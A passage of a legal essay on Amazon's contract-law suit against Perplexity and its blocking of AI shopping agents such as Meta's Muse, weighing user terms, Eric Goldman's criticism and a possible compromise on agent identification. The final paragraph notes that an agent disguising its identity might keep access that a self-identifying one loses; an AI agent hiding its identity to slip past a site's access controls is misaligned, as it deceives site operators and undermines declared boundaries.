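Amazon can still rely on contract law. The August opinion noted that Amazon can regulate access through the terms its users accept, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that website owners might sue for trespass or unfair competition. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's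 assistant, the evening before the filing. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had agreed to.

A contract avoids the objection that Amazon is imposing its rules on strangers, because every customer has accepted the terms. But few customers will have read them, and none could negotiate. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that website owners need the power to fend off hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they need. He also warns that if the law enforces every term they write, ordinary people could face serious legal trouble for visiting a site without checking what it forbids.

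None of the three claims rules can help here, since an agent either has access to an account or doesn't. The parties could still divide the dispute by subject. For example, agents might have to identify themselves, as Amazon wants, while Amazon might have to admit any that met a published security standard, as customers would presumably like. At present Amazon also wants to decide which agents to let in, and PYMNTS reports that Amazon has already blocked dozens of them. An agent that identifies itself therefore risks losing access that a disguised one might keep, which is a poor incentive in a system of declared boundaries.
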